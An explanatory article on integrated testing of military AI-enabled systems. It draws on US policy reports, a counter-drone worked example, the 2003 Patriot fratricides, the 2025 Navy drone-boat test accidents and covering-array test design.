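# Integrated testing of defence AI: interactions between machines, interactions with people, and which subsystem failures to test first

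## What is integrated testing of defence AI, and who has called for it?

Integrated testing of defence AI means testing the parts of a military system together, including the people, to learn how they behave as a whole. Those parts might be a radar, a model that labels camera images, a software agent that drafts a plan, a weapon and the soldier at the console. At least one part relies on AI, usually a model trained on data, which makes the whole an AI-enabled system. Different teams tend to build the parts, and each team tests its own first. Good results from those separate tests do not guarantee that the parts will work well together, as the next section explains. Since 2020, several groups of American experts have urged the Pentagon to test the whole system directly.

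### Test vocabulary

In "test and evaluation", testing produces data about how a system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluation is the judgment of those data against stated criteria. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction and separates both activities from the decision to field the system. Whoever makes that decision is typically outside the test organisation and weighs the evaluators' judgment alongside operational need, cost and schedule, so a poor test result does not by itself keep a system out of service.

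Engineers verify a system by checking it against its written specification. They validate it by checking that it does what its users need, in the use they intend. A camera specified to label daylight images accurately could pass verification and still be close to useless to a unit that works mostly at night. American officials often abbreviate test, evaluation, verification and validation to TEVV.

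The test article is the exact configuration under test, including the version of the model, the sensor, the surrounding software and the operators' level of training. Testers group test articles into levels by size. A component is the smallest piece they test by itself, such as a single trained model. A subsystem is a part of the system with its own function, such as a camera and the model that processes its images. The system is everything the mission needs, including the operators. A system of systems is a group of systems that could each work alone but share a task, such as several air-defence units that exchange what they detect.

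Software engineers have their own term, integration testing, but disagree on what it covers. Pretschner and Gregor, of the Technical University of Munich, point to several definitions in the literature and standards, and to practices that differ between and even within organisations. They distinguish integration testing from testing units, subsystems and whole systems.

Testing is also classed as developmental or operational, depending on who does it and why. Developmental testing helps engineers build the system and, according to the Defense Science Board (2024), a panel that advises the Pentagon, checks whether it meets its design requirements. In operational testing, typical users operate the system under realistic conditions. This traditionally follows developmental testing. The board recommended moving to continuous testing that would extend into training and operations.

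Here, "integrated testing" means testing the assembled parts together, whoever plans the trial. "Integrated systems testing" is a safer name for this, because in US defence usage "integrated testing" often means that developmental and operational testers plan their trials together and share the data, so that one flight or one firing serves both. A programme can do all of that while testing only a single component.

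### An example: a counter-drone defence

A defence that protects an airfield against small drones might have six parts. A radar detects moving objects. A camera classifier, which is a model trained on labelled images, marks each object as a drone, a bird or an aircraft. A fusion tracker combines the outputs of the radar and classifier, and keeps and updates one record, or track, for each object. A threat-ranking recommender, also a trained model, ranks the tracks by danger and proposes which object to engage first. An operator accepts, changes or rejects the proposal. An interceptor then flies at the chosen target.

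| From | To | What passes | Kind of link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | Fusion tracker | Position, speed and time of each detection | Machine to machine |
| Camera classifier | Fusion tracker | A label for each object, with a confidence score | Machine to machine |
| Fusion tracker | Threat-ranking recommender | Tracks: where each object is, where it is heading, what it probably is | Machine to machine |
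| Threat-ranking recommender | Operator | A ranked list of threats and a proposed engagement | Human to machine |
| Operator | Interceptor | An order to engage or to hold fire, with the chosen track | Human to machine |

Each row is an interface, where one part passes data, commands or language to another part or to a person. Neither sensor has a direct link to the operator, so everything the operator knows about the sky has gone through the tracker and the recommender. An operator who doubts a proposal therefore has little independent information to check it against.

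In this layout, running the classifier on images that its developers held back from training is a component test. Pointing the camera and classifier at real drones on a range is a subsystem test. A system test needs all six parts, with a person in the operator's role. If the airfield's defence also receives tracks from a neighbouring unit, testing the two units together is a system-of-systems test.

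### The calls for testing the whole

Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defense for policy, wrote *Building Trust through Testing* with Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz and released it on 5 October 2020. The report concerns machine learning, including deep learning. Its central claim is that robust testing would raise trust in these systems and so bring them into service sooner, according to *Building Trust Through Testing*, a launch event notice from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). But some in the Pentagon worried that testing would be a "bottleneck", according to a remark by Jane Pinelis, then head of testing at its Joint AI Center, in CSET's *Former National Security Leaders Want DOD to Work More Collaboratively*, which carries a news story on the report.

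Integration enters the 2020 report as an obstacle. According to CSET's *Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence Development*, Flournoy and her co-authors counted "complex system integration" among the difficulties of fielding AI, next to brittleness and the availability of data. Their three main recommendations were institutional:

- investment in priority research with industry and academia
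- a coordinating body for testing within the Office of the Secretary of Defense
- a risk-based framework for the testing and safety of machine learning

They also wanted Congress to give the department new budget authority to buy test tools and studies. At the launch, Flournoy urged spending on red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. Pinelis, a panellist and not an author, spoke most directly about the human side, saying that people who design tools to help humans should also consider how those humans might behave.

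The most specific advice came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created. An appendix to its final report, delivered on 1 March 2021, recommends practices for building and fielding AI. Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) issued the same material separately in April as *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*. The commission had published an earlier version in July 2020, some months before Flournoy's report, so the two efforts overlapped.

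Horvitz and colleagues list among unintended failures the damaging behaviour that arises when several AI systems interact after their makers "developed and tested" each one "in isolation". The systems might belong to one armed service, different agencies, an ally or an adversary, and may interact without anyone having planned it. The chapter on system performance makes recommendations based on this warning.

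Horvitz and colleagues recommend testing machine-machine interaction wherever systems form a system of systems. Their example is a pipeline in which a track manager and classifier feed a target prioritiser, which may in turn feed a tool that pairs weapons with targets. The airfield's chain is nearly the same. They also count the humans "in and on the loop" as agents in the pipeline. Composed systems often fail because one part breaks an assumption that nobody had challenged, so they advise testers to stress the interfaces first, using extreme inputs and conditions that contradict designers' assumptions about the environment and use. These tests should cover both accidental violations and deliberate attacks. At the airfield, testers could send the tracker a label that arrives several seconds late, or two radar detections with the same time stamp.

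The advice for human-machine interaction is to measure how well the human and the AI perform as a team, instead of the AI alone. The benchmark may be the best current performance of either a human operator or an existing human-machine team. An evaluator at the airfield would want to know whether an operator with the recommender beats an experienced operator who has only the radar and camera displays, and a high score for the recommender's rankings would not be enough to show that.

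To deal with subsystem failures, Horvitz and colleagues call on designers to build an architecture that monitors its components, handles their errors and, where feasible, falls back to a reliable degraded mode. Testers should then confirm that the detection and recovery mechanisms work, especially where a failure would have the worst consequences. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a summary chapter of NSCAI's final report, adds that AI components should validate the data they receive and the data they pass on. These recommendations all concern whether the safeguards work. How far the damage spreads when they fail is a bigger question that needs its own methods.

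For machine-machine interaction, Horvitz and colleagues rely on problems that industry had documented when it combined several AI systems into larger ones, so their evidence is largely commercial. They tell agencies to test composed systems, but in the same chapter they ask for research into how to do it, including work on game theory and on mixed groups of humans and machines. They also accept that some combinations will go untested. If two allies connect their systems during an operation, no developer could have tried that configuration beforehand, so part of the confidence has to come from monitoring in service.

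In its own, broader summary, the NSCAI said that assurance has to cover performance "when interacting with humans and other systems", and that the methods testers use for older systems cannot provide this assurance. The commissioners asked the Pentagon for a framework that includes continuous testing and for test ranges that mix live, virtual and simulated elements. They also noted that people trust machines too much in some contexts and too little in others, and asked for better measurement of how people perform when working with AI.

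Two years later, a committee of the US National Academies examined the Air Force's ability to test AI. The fundamental question behind its task, according to the National Academies, was how much testing is enough. The summary of *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) lists the committee's priorities, which include human-systems integration (such as human-AI teaming), virtual environments for simulated data, dedicated resources and a test culture suited to AI. The National Academies recommended that a senior official for AI testing drive the changes and report to the Secretary of the Air Force.

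The committee treated integrating machines as part of ordinary test work. The National Academies define developmental testing as covering components, subsystems and the integration of hardware with software, while operational testing concerns the mission and uses representative personnel. The committee's account of failure is more distinctive because it starts with gradual decline, as when dirt builds up on a sensor or the landscape in satellite images changes, and the data drift away from those on which the model learned. The National Academies warn that such drift can degrade a single AI element, an independent system or a "joint cognitive system", meaning people and machines that share the thinking for a task. At the airfield, a dirty lens would first cause a fault in the camera, then errors in the tracks, and then errors in what the operator believes.

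A test team could act most directly on the 2021 recommendations. More of the main recommendations in the other two reports concern who should be in charge and what resources testers need.

At a 2024 summit on military AI in Seoul, Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, a group with members from the United States, Britain, Australia and Singapore, observed that discussion had focused much more on testing algorithms than on testing human-machine teams (*Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, 2024). The systems have since grown more complicated. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. It promised rigorous testing, and Richard and colleagues start from that promise. They distinguish the model, the agent (the model plus its memory, tools and control loop) and the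 deployed system of agents and operators, and they argue that certain behaviours appear only in the deployed system.

### How the Pentagon divides the work

The main guidance for developmental testing is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025), written for government test teams. The second section gives an overview of AI-enabled systems and the tasks of developmental testing, the third covers methods specific to machine learning, and the fourth covers the people testers must work with earlier than they used to, such as those who write contracts and requirements.

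The guidance covers datasets, then the models that learn from them, then the systems that contain those models. It focuses on machine-learning models because they are sensitive to small changes in input, often opaque and quick to change configuration, which makes it harder to generalise from any particular test. The Department of Defense sees no unique difficulty in carrying a specification from component level up to system level when the AI follows rules written by people. The department names emergent behaviour, calibrated trust and human-machine teaming as areas where testing will be critical. It leaves a fuller treatment of generative AI, reinforcement learning and safety engineering to later releases.

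The second section of the guidebook also covers a four-part framework that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2024) announced in May 2024. The middle column of the table below follows the short definitions in the CDAO's February 2024 slides, *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), and the right-hand column applies them to the airfield.

| Part | What testers evaluate | At the airfield |
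|---|---|---|
| AI model | Models and data, on measures that reflect the system and the mission | The classifier's labels on images it has not seen before |
| Systems integration | Reliability, functionality, interoperability, compatibility and security of a model within a system | Whether the tracker receives the classifier's labels on time and reads the scores correctly |
| Human-systems integration | Whether the AI helps people observe, orient themselves, decide and carry out the mission | Whether the operator accepts good proposals and rejects bad ones |
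| Operational | The AI-enabled capability on representative missions, in a realistic environment, against realistic adversaries | A mock raid against the whole defence and its usual crew |

The first part deals with a component and the other three with assemblies, so the framework does make room for integrated testing. But its definition of systems integration puts one model at the centre and treats the rest as its surroundings. The airfield has two trained models with a tracker between them, and no one is clearly responsible for an error that occurs only when both models go wrong until the operational test, when repairs are expensive. This is a strict reading of a one-line definition, and a sensible team could interpret it more broadly. The CDAO is more explicit in its *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of its toolkit for responsible AI. A checklist there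 calls for unit tests of each component in isolation and, separately, for integration tests of how the components interact. For swarms, it includes a question about whether testers have tried the devices together.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in effect since 9 December 2024, assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for the operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A companion guide for developmental testers, the department's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), published in September 2025, recommends breaking down both the mission and the system, testing the pieces repeatedly, and combining the evidence to judge whether the whole can be trusted. In the guidebook, the department acknowledges that its models and measures of human-autonomy teaming are not yet comprehensive or mature, so testers studying how operators work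 with these systems still have to work out much of what to measure.

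## Why can components that pass their own tests fail together?

A component test shows how one part behaves on inputs that its testers chose. Once engineers connect it to other parts, it receives whatever those parts send, and its output matters only through what the next part or the operator does with it. Schmidt, Guertin and Robert observe in *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* that failures in interdependent military systems often surface "at the seams". The seams at the airfield are the five interfaces.

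### What component scores imply

In the simplest case, the components do not affect one another. Suppose that for each drone approaching the airfield, the radar has to detect it, the classifier has to label it, the tracker has to attach the label to the right track, and the recommender has to rank it near the top. Each step works 95% of the time. If the failures are independent, meaning that a failure at one step does not change the chance of a failure at another, all four steps work in 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81%, of cases. At least one step fails for nearly one drone in five, although every team can report a score of 95%. For the whole chain to reach 95%, each step would need to work about 98.7% of the time.

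The assumption of independence matters less here than one might expect. If no drone had more than one failure, the four failure rates would add up to 20%, and the chain would work 80% of the time. If all the failures fell on the same drones, it would work 95% of the time. So testers can tell from the component scores that the chain works between 80% and 95% of the time, but they have to run the parts together to narrow that range.

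Even the 80% floor depends on each part keeping its score after installation. Suppose the recommender scored 95% on tracks its developers had cleaned by hand, but manages only 85% on tracks from the real tracker. The chain then works about 73% of the time, which is below the range. Richard and colleagues raise a similar problem for software agents. Testers can describe the variation in a single model output statistically, but in a chain each output becomes the next input, which changes how repeated trials should be interpreted.

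### Errors that travel

Such a drop is likely because the recommender's developers probably trained it on recorded tracks with the duplicates and breaks removed. In service, the tracker will sometimes split one drone into two tracks, or swap the identities of two drones whose paths cross. If the training data contained no drone that vanishes and reappears 200 metres away, the recommender's ranking of such an object is close to a guess. A larger test on the same clean recordings would not help, since it would only measure performance on clean tracks more precisely.

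Information about uncertainty can also be lost between components. Suppose the classifier labels a bird "drone" with a confidence score of 0.55, and the tracker keeps the label but drops the score. The operator then sees the same symbol as for a drone that scored 0.99. Passing the score along helps only if it means the same thing in both components. If the classifier is right on just 70% of the labels it scores at 0.9, a tracker that treats 0.9 as a 90% chance of being correct will give those labels too much weight. An ordinary accuracy test counts each mislabelled bird as one error, whether a later component could catch it or it would go straight through to the operator, although this difference matters a great deal for the whole system.

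### Shared causes

Designers often add a second component to catch the errors of the first. Suppose the airfield buys a second camera classifier from another supplier, so that the defence mislabels an object only when both classifiers are wrong. Each mislabels 5% of objects. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on one object in 400 (0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%).

Now suppose that half of the first classifier's errors are also errors of the second. Both are then wrong on 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% of objects, or one in 40. That is ten times the rate for independent errors, although the individual scores have not changed. Testers cannot distinguish these two cases by testing the classifiers separately, however many images they use. They have to show both classifiers the same images and count those on which both fail. With 1,000 images they would expect two or three such failures if the errors are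 independent and about 25 if half are shared, so the test need not be expensive.

A common-cause failure occurs when several parts fail for the same reason. Two suppliers may have trained their camera systems on the same public images or started from the same pre-trained model, and fog affects both cameras. A radar and a camera have less in common, which favours mixing sensor types, though one faulty clock or power supply could still disable both. Overlapping errors defeat the purpose of a backup, because it fails along with the part it is meant to replace. They do no extra harm in a chain of parts that must all work, since a single error there is already enough to lose the drone.

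### Loops, clocks and operators

Suppose the camera can turn, and engineers let the recommender point it at the top-ranked track. If a bird starts near the top, the camera takes more images of it than of anything else, which gives the classifier more chances to label it "drone". Each such label keeps the bird at the top, while a real drone further down the list stays unlabelled because the camera never turns to it. The classifier's test on stored images could not have revealed this feedback loop, because the classifier's output didn't affect which image came next. A slower loop forms if engineers retrain the recommender on operators' past decisions, because when operators accept most proposals, those decisions mostly repeat the recommender's own earlier output.

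Timing can make components fail together even when each works correctly. If a classifier takes two seconds to process an image, a drone flying at 20 metres per second moves 40 metres in that time. If the tracker then attaches the label to whichever track is now nearest to the place in the image, a correct "bird" label could end up on a drone. The same problem can arise if one component measures height from sea level and another from the ground. In practice, each team can still show that its own component met its specification. Richard and colleagues warn that outputs which are valid for each component may conflict once the components are combined, and that people then struggle to trace the resulting behaviour to any one of them.

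Finally, a new component can stop people from catching errors they used to catch. Before the airfield had a recommender, an operator watching the camera picture would have seen the supposed drone flapping and recognised a bird. That check was probably never written into a specification, so nobody reviewing the specification will notice its loss when a new console replaces the picture with a ranked list. Even if the operator keeps the picture, there may be no time to look at it, since 20 proposals a minute leave three seconds for each. According to Richard and colleagues, opaque, adaptive agents that delegate work to one another weaken the operator's understanding of the system, shorten the time available to step in and make supervision more work. They conclude that an operator's presence does not prove oversight. People also tend to defer to automated advice, a habit known as automation bias.

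### The Patriot fratricides of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Its radar tracks objects, its software classifies them, and in 2003 a small crew in a van supervised the firing. During the invasion of Iraq that year, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. The system had classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. These two shootdowns made up 18% of the eleven engagements in which American Patriot units fired, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study from the Army Research Laboratory. In a third incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

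Patriot did well at its assigned job. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that it engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. The full report is classified. In a public summary, the board cautions that the friendly-fire incidents involved complex chains of events and that the data were often too limited to establish exact causes, but it identifies several shortfalls.

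One was identification, for which Patriot relied on an electronic system called Mode IV. A battery sends a coded query and a friendly aircraft answers automatically. Mode IV "performed very poorly", which did not surprise the board because the same thing had happened in many training exercises. The scale of the operation made this dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over an area with some 60 Patriot fire units, so the board estimated that the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Over a million observations, a one-in-a-million failure would be expected about once.

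Other systems might have corrected a wrong classification, but communications were weak. People tended to assume that Patriot, the AWACS radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships routinely exchanged data and matched their tracks. The board found that the links, the ability to match tracks from different sensors and the overall design for sharing information were "simply not there". A battery's closest contact was its battalion headquarters, and in some cases even that connection was poor.

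That left the crew, but Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Although the board accepted that heavy missile attacks would call for such a design, friendly flights in Iraq outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Patriot officers had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Hawley reports that the Patriot crew in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds to decide.

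Testers could apparently have known much of this beforehand. Hawley reports that operational tests had already shown that Patriot's automated logic could misclassify tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and operator training did not cover it. The programme assumed that operators would compensate for the weakness but never tested that assumption. The Army therefore had evidence that both the classification and Mode IV were unreliable, but it lacked evidence about whether a normal crew would catch the errors when both went wrong, which is a question about the whole system.

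A test of that question would need a crew trained to the usual standard and a sky full of friendly aircraft with only an occasional missile. Simulators connected to real Patriot equipment can supply most of the traffic. Testers would turn off the Mode IV replies of some aircraft, cut the link to battalion headquarters, and count how often the crew stopped a wrong engagement in the time available. They would need to cause these faults deliberately because a trial is unlikely to include rare failures by chance. If a failure occurs once in a million observations, a trial with 1,000 observations has about a 0.1% chance of including one.

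There is some evidence that a test with real crews would have exposed the problem before the accident. After the war the Army tested new Patriot software that was meant to correct the faults seen in Iraq, and Hawley's team took part as evaluators. Simulated fratricides were still frequent, as were dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections. Hawley points out that the Army had not trained the test crews properly, so the results don't separate the system's weaknesses from those of its operators. But the Army was going to give the system to crews with similar training, so the results may still have been close to how it would perform in use.

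Nothing in the Patriot case depends on machine learning. A learned classifier in the same position would have created the same difficulties for its crew, and its errors would probably have been harder to predict.

### The Navy's drone boats in 2025

In 2025 the US Navy tested uncrewed boats off California. Some of the trials were part of Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of drones quickly. Different companies made the hulls and the software that steered them, so the trials tested how well the two worked together. At least three trials went wrong between May and July. The public accounts come from journalists, who relied partly on anonymous sources, and they are less complete than the Patriot record.

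In May the Navy tried to launch and recover more than 30 boats from a combat ship. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown* excerpts a Wall Street Journal article about the trial by Shelby Holliday and colleagues (27 November 2025). The boats ran Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril. More than a dozen rejected their inputs and automatically idled as a fail-safe, according to a longer excerpt in a blog post hostile to the company, *“Fake It till You Make It,” Huh?* (2025). The drifting boats became a hazard to other vessels, and crews towed them ashore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected and vetted at once.

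Stopping is a sensible response for a single boat that cannot make sense of its orders, but a dozen boats stopped in the dark, in the path of other vessels, are a danger that no test of one boat would reveal. If each of 30 boats had an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of 13 or more failing in the same trial would be less than one in a billion. The boats almost certainly failed for a shared reason, possibly the configuration that the sailors complained about.

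The June accident was more dangerous. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), an excerpt from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, gives the fullest account. Support vessels were towing drone boats out to sea with their engines in neutral and their autonomy switched off. An operator on the dock accidentally sent one boat a message that disabled its safety lock, and its autonomy mode came on. In that mode, software from the contractor L3Harris had to keep the boat 80 metres from every other object, but the boat was still tied to the towboat. It sped off, swerved across the towboat's bow and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. The drone then turned back towards the towboat, for reasons that remain unclear. Another captain steered a vessel between them, and a third crew pulled the man out of the water. The accident and rescue took about three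 minutes. The Navy ended the test early and asked the Coast Guard and the harbour patrol for help, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*.

An 80-metre rule works well in open water, and towing is an ordinary way to get a boat out of harbour. But the two are incompatible, and only the lock prevented them from being in use at the same time. When the lock failed, the towboat captain had no way to take control of the drone.

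In July, during a Navy test meant to show off the Pentagon's best drone boats, one boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another drone boat struck its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, names the boats' makers as Saronic and BlackSea. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both this collision and the June capsizing came from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. This explanation rests on one anonymous source, though for June it fits Manson's account reasonably well.

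Saronic, BlackSea and the Navy declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million. An L3Harris executive said the company stood behind the safety of its product, and a spokesperson told Manson that the operator who caused the June accident did not work for L3Harris. That may well be true, but if one mistaken message from the dock can set a towed boat in motion, the system includes the operator and the operator's mistakes.

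### The makers' defence

In *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, Chomsky quotes the company's admission that "we do fail … a lot" and its explanation that more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year. Anduril argued that large integration events are the right place for problems to appear because they bring together systems built on different assumptions. It gave the towed boats as an example, and said it had fixed the software fault before testing resumed. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, accused the Journal of presenting normal setbacks in hardware development as dysfunction, according to TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ 'we fail a lot' hit piece* (2025).

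If some faults exist only between parts, testers have to join the parts to find them, and it is far better to do that in a trial than in a war. A programme whose integration trials never fail is probably running easy trials. A list of failures means little without the number of attempts, but outsiders also need the number of failures to judge a claim that failures are rare. Anduril's spokesperson described failures of the company's Altius drones as "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, but Reuters could not determine how many Altius flights had failed.

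Whether the defence covers a particular failure depends partly on whether a cheaper test would have found it. A cheaper test probably would have found the June failure. Engineers could have tied a boat to the quay, sent it the unlocking message and checked what the software commanded when an object was inside the 80-metre limit. That test requires no open water and nobody in a towboat. Too little is public about the May fault to judge whether a cheaper test would have found it.

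It also depends on how well the organisers prepared for failure. If failures are a normal part of testing, the people nearest to the machine need a way to stop it, and in June the towboat captain had none. This is a criticism of whoever planned the trial at least as much as of the software's maker. The July event was partly a showcase. Organisers who want to impress an audience have reasons to avoid the difficult conditions that expose faults, so a failure there is harder to count as a deliberate discovery.

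Someone then has to act on what the trial found. After the June accident, engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently, and rival companies were to start sharing safety lessons. This is how the makers' argument is supposed to work. The May trial is less reassuring, because it had already shown that idle drone boats are a hazard to other vessels, yet in July a moving drone boat hit an idle one. The software faults may have been unrelated, but anyone planning the July event could have prepared for a stalled boat. It is unclear from the public accounts whether anyone tried.

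Training exercises had repeatedly exposed Patriot's Mode IV failures, and operational tests had exposed the misclassification, but the Army went to war with both problems unresolved. Hawley gives an administrative reason why some test findings are not acted on. When an Army test reveals a fault in equipment, the programme manager has to produce a repair plan, and the independent evaluator monitors it. When the fault lies in training or procedures, the evaluator can only inform the commands responsible, and they do not have to reply. A fault in how the software and its crew work together can easily be treated as a training or procedural fault, even if changing the software would be the better repair.

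## How are the interactions between AI systems tested?

To test how machines interact, testers first list everything the parts pass to one another. The airfield's design shows three links between machines: radar to tracker, classifier to tracker, and tracker to recommender. Testers also have to look for links the design doesn't show, because parts that share a computer can disturb each other even if they exchange no data. If the classifier and the tracker run on the same computer, for example, a large flock of birds could keep the classifier busy and slow the tracker down.

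### Checking what the parts exchange

For each link, testers first check the message format, including which fields a message contains, what type each one is and how often messages should arrive. Software can check this on every message. Checking what the values mean takes more work, because a height measured from the wrong level is still a valid number. The surest method is to compare the data at both ends of the link with measurements of a known object. For example, testers could fly a drone carrying a position recorder past the radar, then compare the recorder's position and time with what the radar sent and what the tracker stored. To check confidence scores, testers need to count correct labels over many cases, not just one flight. Of 1,000 labels that the classifier scores near 0.9, about 900 should be correct.

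Testers also need to know what each part does when a message is late, missing or contains impossible values. If the tracker receives no labels for five seconds, it might keep the last label, mark the object as unknown or drop the track. All three are defensible, but a recommender trained on tracks from one design may do badly with tracks from another. Specifications often leave this behaviour out, so testers have to stop the messages and observe how each part responds.

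In April 2024 the CDAO published *Systems Integration Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Capabilities*, a framework on what a test strategy should consider at this level. The office's five headings for systems integration can serve as a checklist for a single link. For the link from classifier to tracker, they might become these questions:

- Functionality: does the right label reach the right track?
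- Reliability: does the link keep working through a 12-hour shift?
- Interoperability: does the tracker interpret labels and scores as the classifier's developers meant them?
- Compatibility: can both programs share a computer without slowing each other?
- Security: does the tracker reject a label from an impostor?

### Joining the parts step by step

It is usually quicker to add one part at a time, using software in place of neighbouring parts not yet connected, than to connect all the parts at once. If everything is connected at once, a fault could lie in any part or link. With one part added at a time, testers can first check the newest part and its links when a new fault appears, though that part may only have exposed an older fault elsewhere.

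At the airfield, a team might first run the recommender on tracks that its developers cleaned by hand. They would then run the real tracker on the original radar and camera recordings of the same raids and feed its output to the recommender. Any drop in the recommender's score, like the hypothetical fall from 95% to 85% earlier, results from joining the two parts.

A test harness feeds inputs to a system and records its outputs. Harnesses for single models are fairly well understood. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024), a study for the Pentagon, found that harnesses for whole AI systems need more research because they have to account for interactions with users, with other systems and with AI that changes over time.

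### From simulation to live trials

Once the parts work together on recordings, testers replace the artificial surroundings with real ones in stages.

| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The software | Feedback loops, rare combinations, small differences over thousands of runs | Anything the simulation's builders left out or got wrong |
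| Hardware in the loop | The software on its own computers, with some real equipment receiving artificial signals | Delays, overloads, faults in connections | Weather, clutter and other effects absent from the artificial signals |
| Mixed live and simulated range | Some of the drones, sensors and crew | Behaviour in raids too large or dangerous to fly | Sensor errors on the simulated objects |
| Live trial | Everything, within safety limits | Physical conditions that nobody thought to simulate | Rare events, small differences, conditions that safety rules forbid |

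The first stage has to be a simulation that reacts to the system, because recordings can't. If the recommender can steer the camera, a recording contains only what the camera filmed while someone else was steering. A reactive simulation can generate the view wherever the camera turns, so the loop described earlier, in which the camera stays on a bird, can form.

Simulated time can also hide timing faults. If a simulator waits for the classifier to finish before it moves the drones, a slow classifier doesn't affect the result. With the hardware in the loop, the clock keeps running while the classifier works, so a two-second delay in labelling shows up in the test.

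A mixed range might fly three real drones and add 40 simulated ones. Test ranges describe such mixtures as "live, virtual and constructive". Live means real people with real equipment, virtual means real people in simulators, and constructive means simulated people with simulated equipment. The point where the simulated drones enter the chain determines which subsystems they test. If engineers insert them as finished tracks, they test the recommender and everything after it, but bypass the radar, the classifier and the tracker. Inserting them as camera images and radar signals tests more of the chain but costs more to build. Fog on the real lens still does not affect the simulated drones unless someone models it. The range's own network can also add delays that testers may mistake for faults in the defence.

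Live trials are the only stage with real weather, radio interference and birds. There are few of them, so a good use for them is to check the simulation. The team predicts the result of each flight beforehand, flies it, and looks for the largest differences between prediction and result. If the simulated tracker loses 2% of drones and the real one loses 15%, the earlier simulated results need rechecking. If the two agree on 20 flights, the team can place some trust in the simulation for similar conditions, but not for untested ones such as a snowstorm.

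### Choosing which combinations to test

Interactions are hard to test partly because there are so many of them. Ten settings with two possible values each, such as clear or foggy weather and an old or new classifier, give 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations. A simulator could run all of them, but that is too many for a live range.

Combinatorial interaction testing is a way of choosing far fewer. Its users accept that they will not try every combination of all ten settings. They insist only that every combination of any two settings (or three, or four) occurs in at least one test. A list of tests that meets this condition is a covering array. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, give a simple construction for pairs. Two of its authors work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has done much of the research on this method.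 Applied to the airfield, the construction gives these six tests:

| Setting (0 / 1) | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Test 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather (clear / fog) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Light (day / night) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Birds (few / many) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Drones (one / ten) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Labels (prompt / late) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
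| Radar data (complete / gaps) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clocks (in step / out of step) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neighbour's tracks (off / on) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Classifier (old / new) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommender (old / new) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For any two rows, all four pairs of values (00, 01, 10 and 11) appear somewhere in the six columns. Fog with late labels, for instance, occurs in tests 2 and 4. The first test sets everything to 0. In the other five, each setting is 1 in three tests, and no two settings are 1 in the same three. There are ten ways to choose three tests from five, so an eleventh setting would need a seventh test.

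Six tests cannot cover every combination of values for three settings, since three two-valued settings have eight combinations. A NIST tutorial (2019) counts 120 ways to choose three settings from ten. Lawrence and colleagues report that the smallest array covering all the combinations for every such choice has 12 tests, and LogiGear Magazine prints one with 13. Covering every choice of four settings takes 24 tests. For five, the exact minimum was unknown when their survey appeared, but it lay between 48 and 56.

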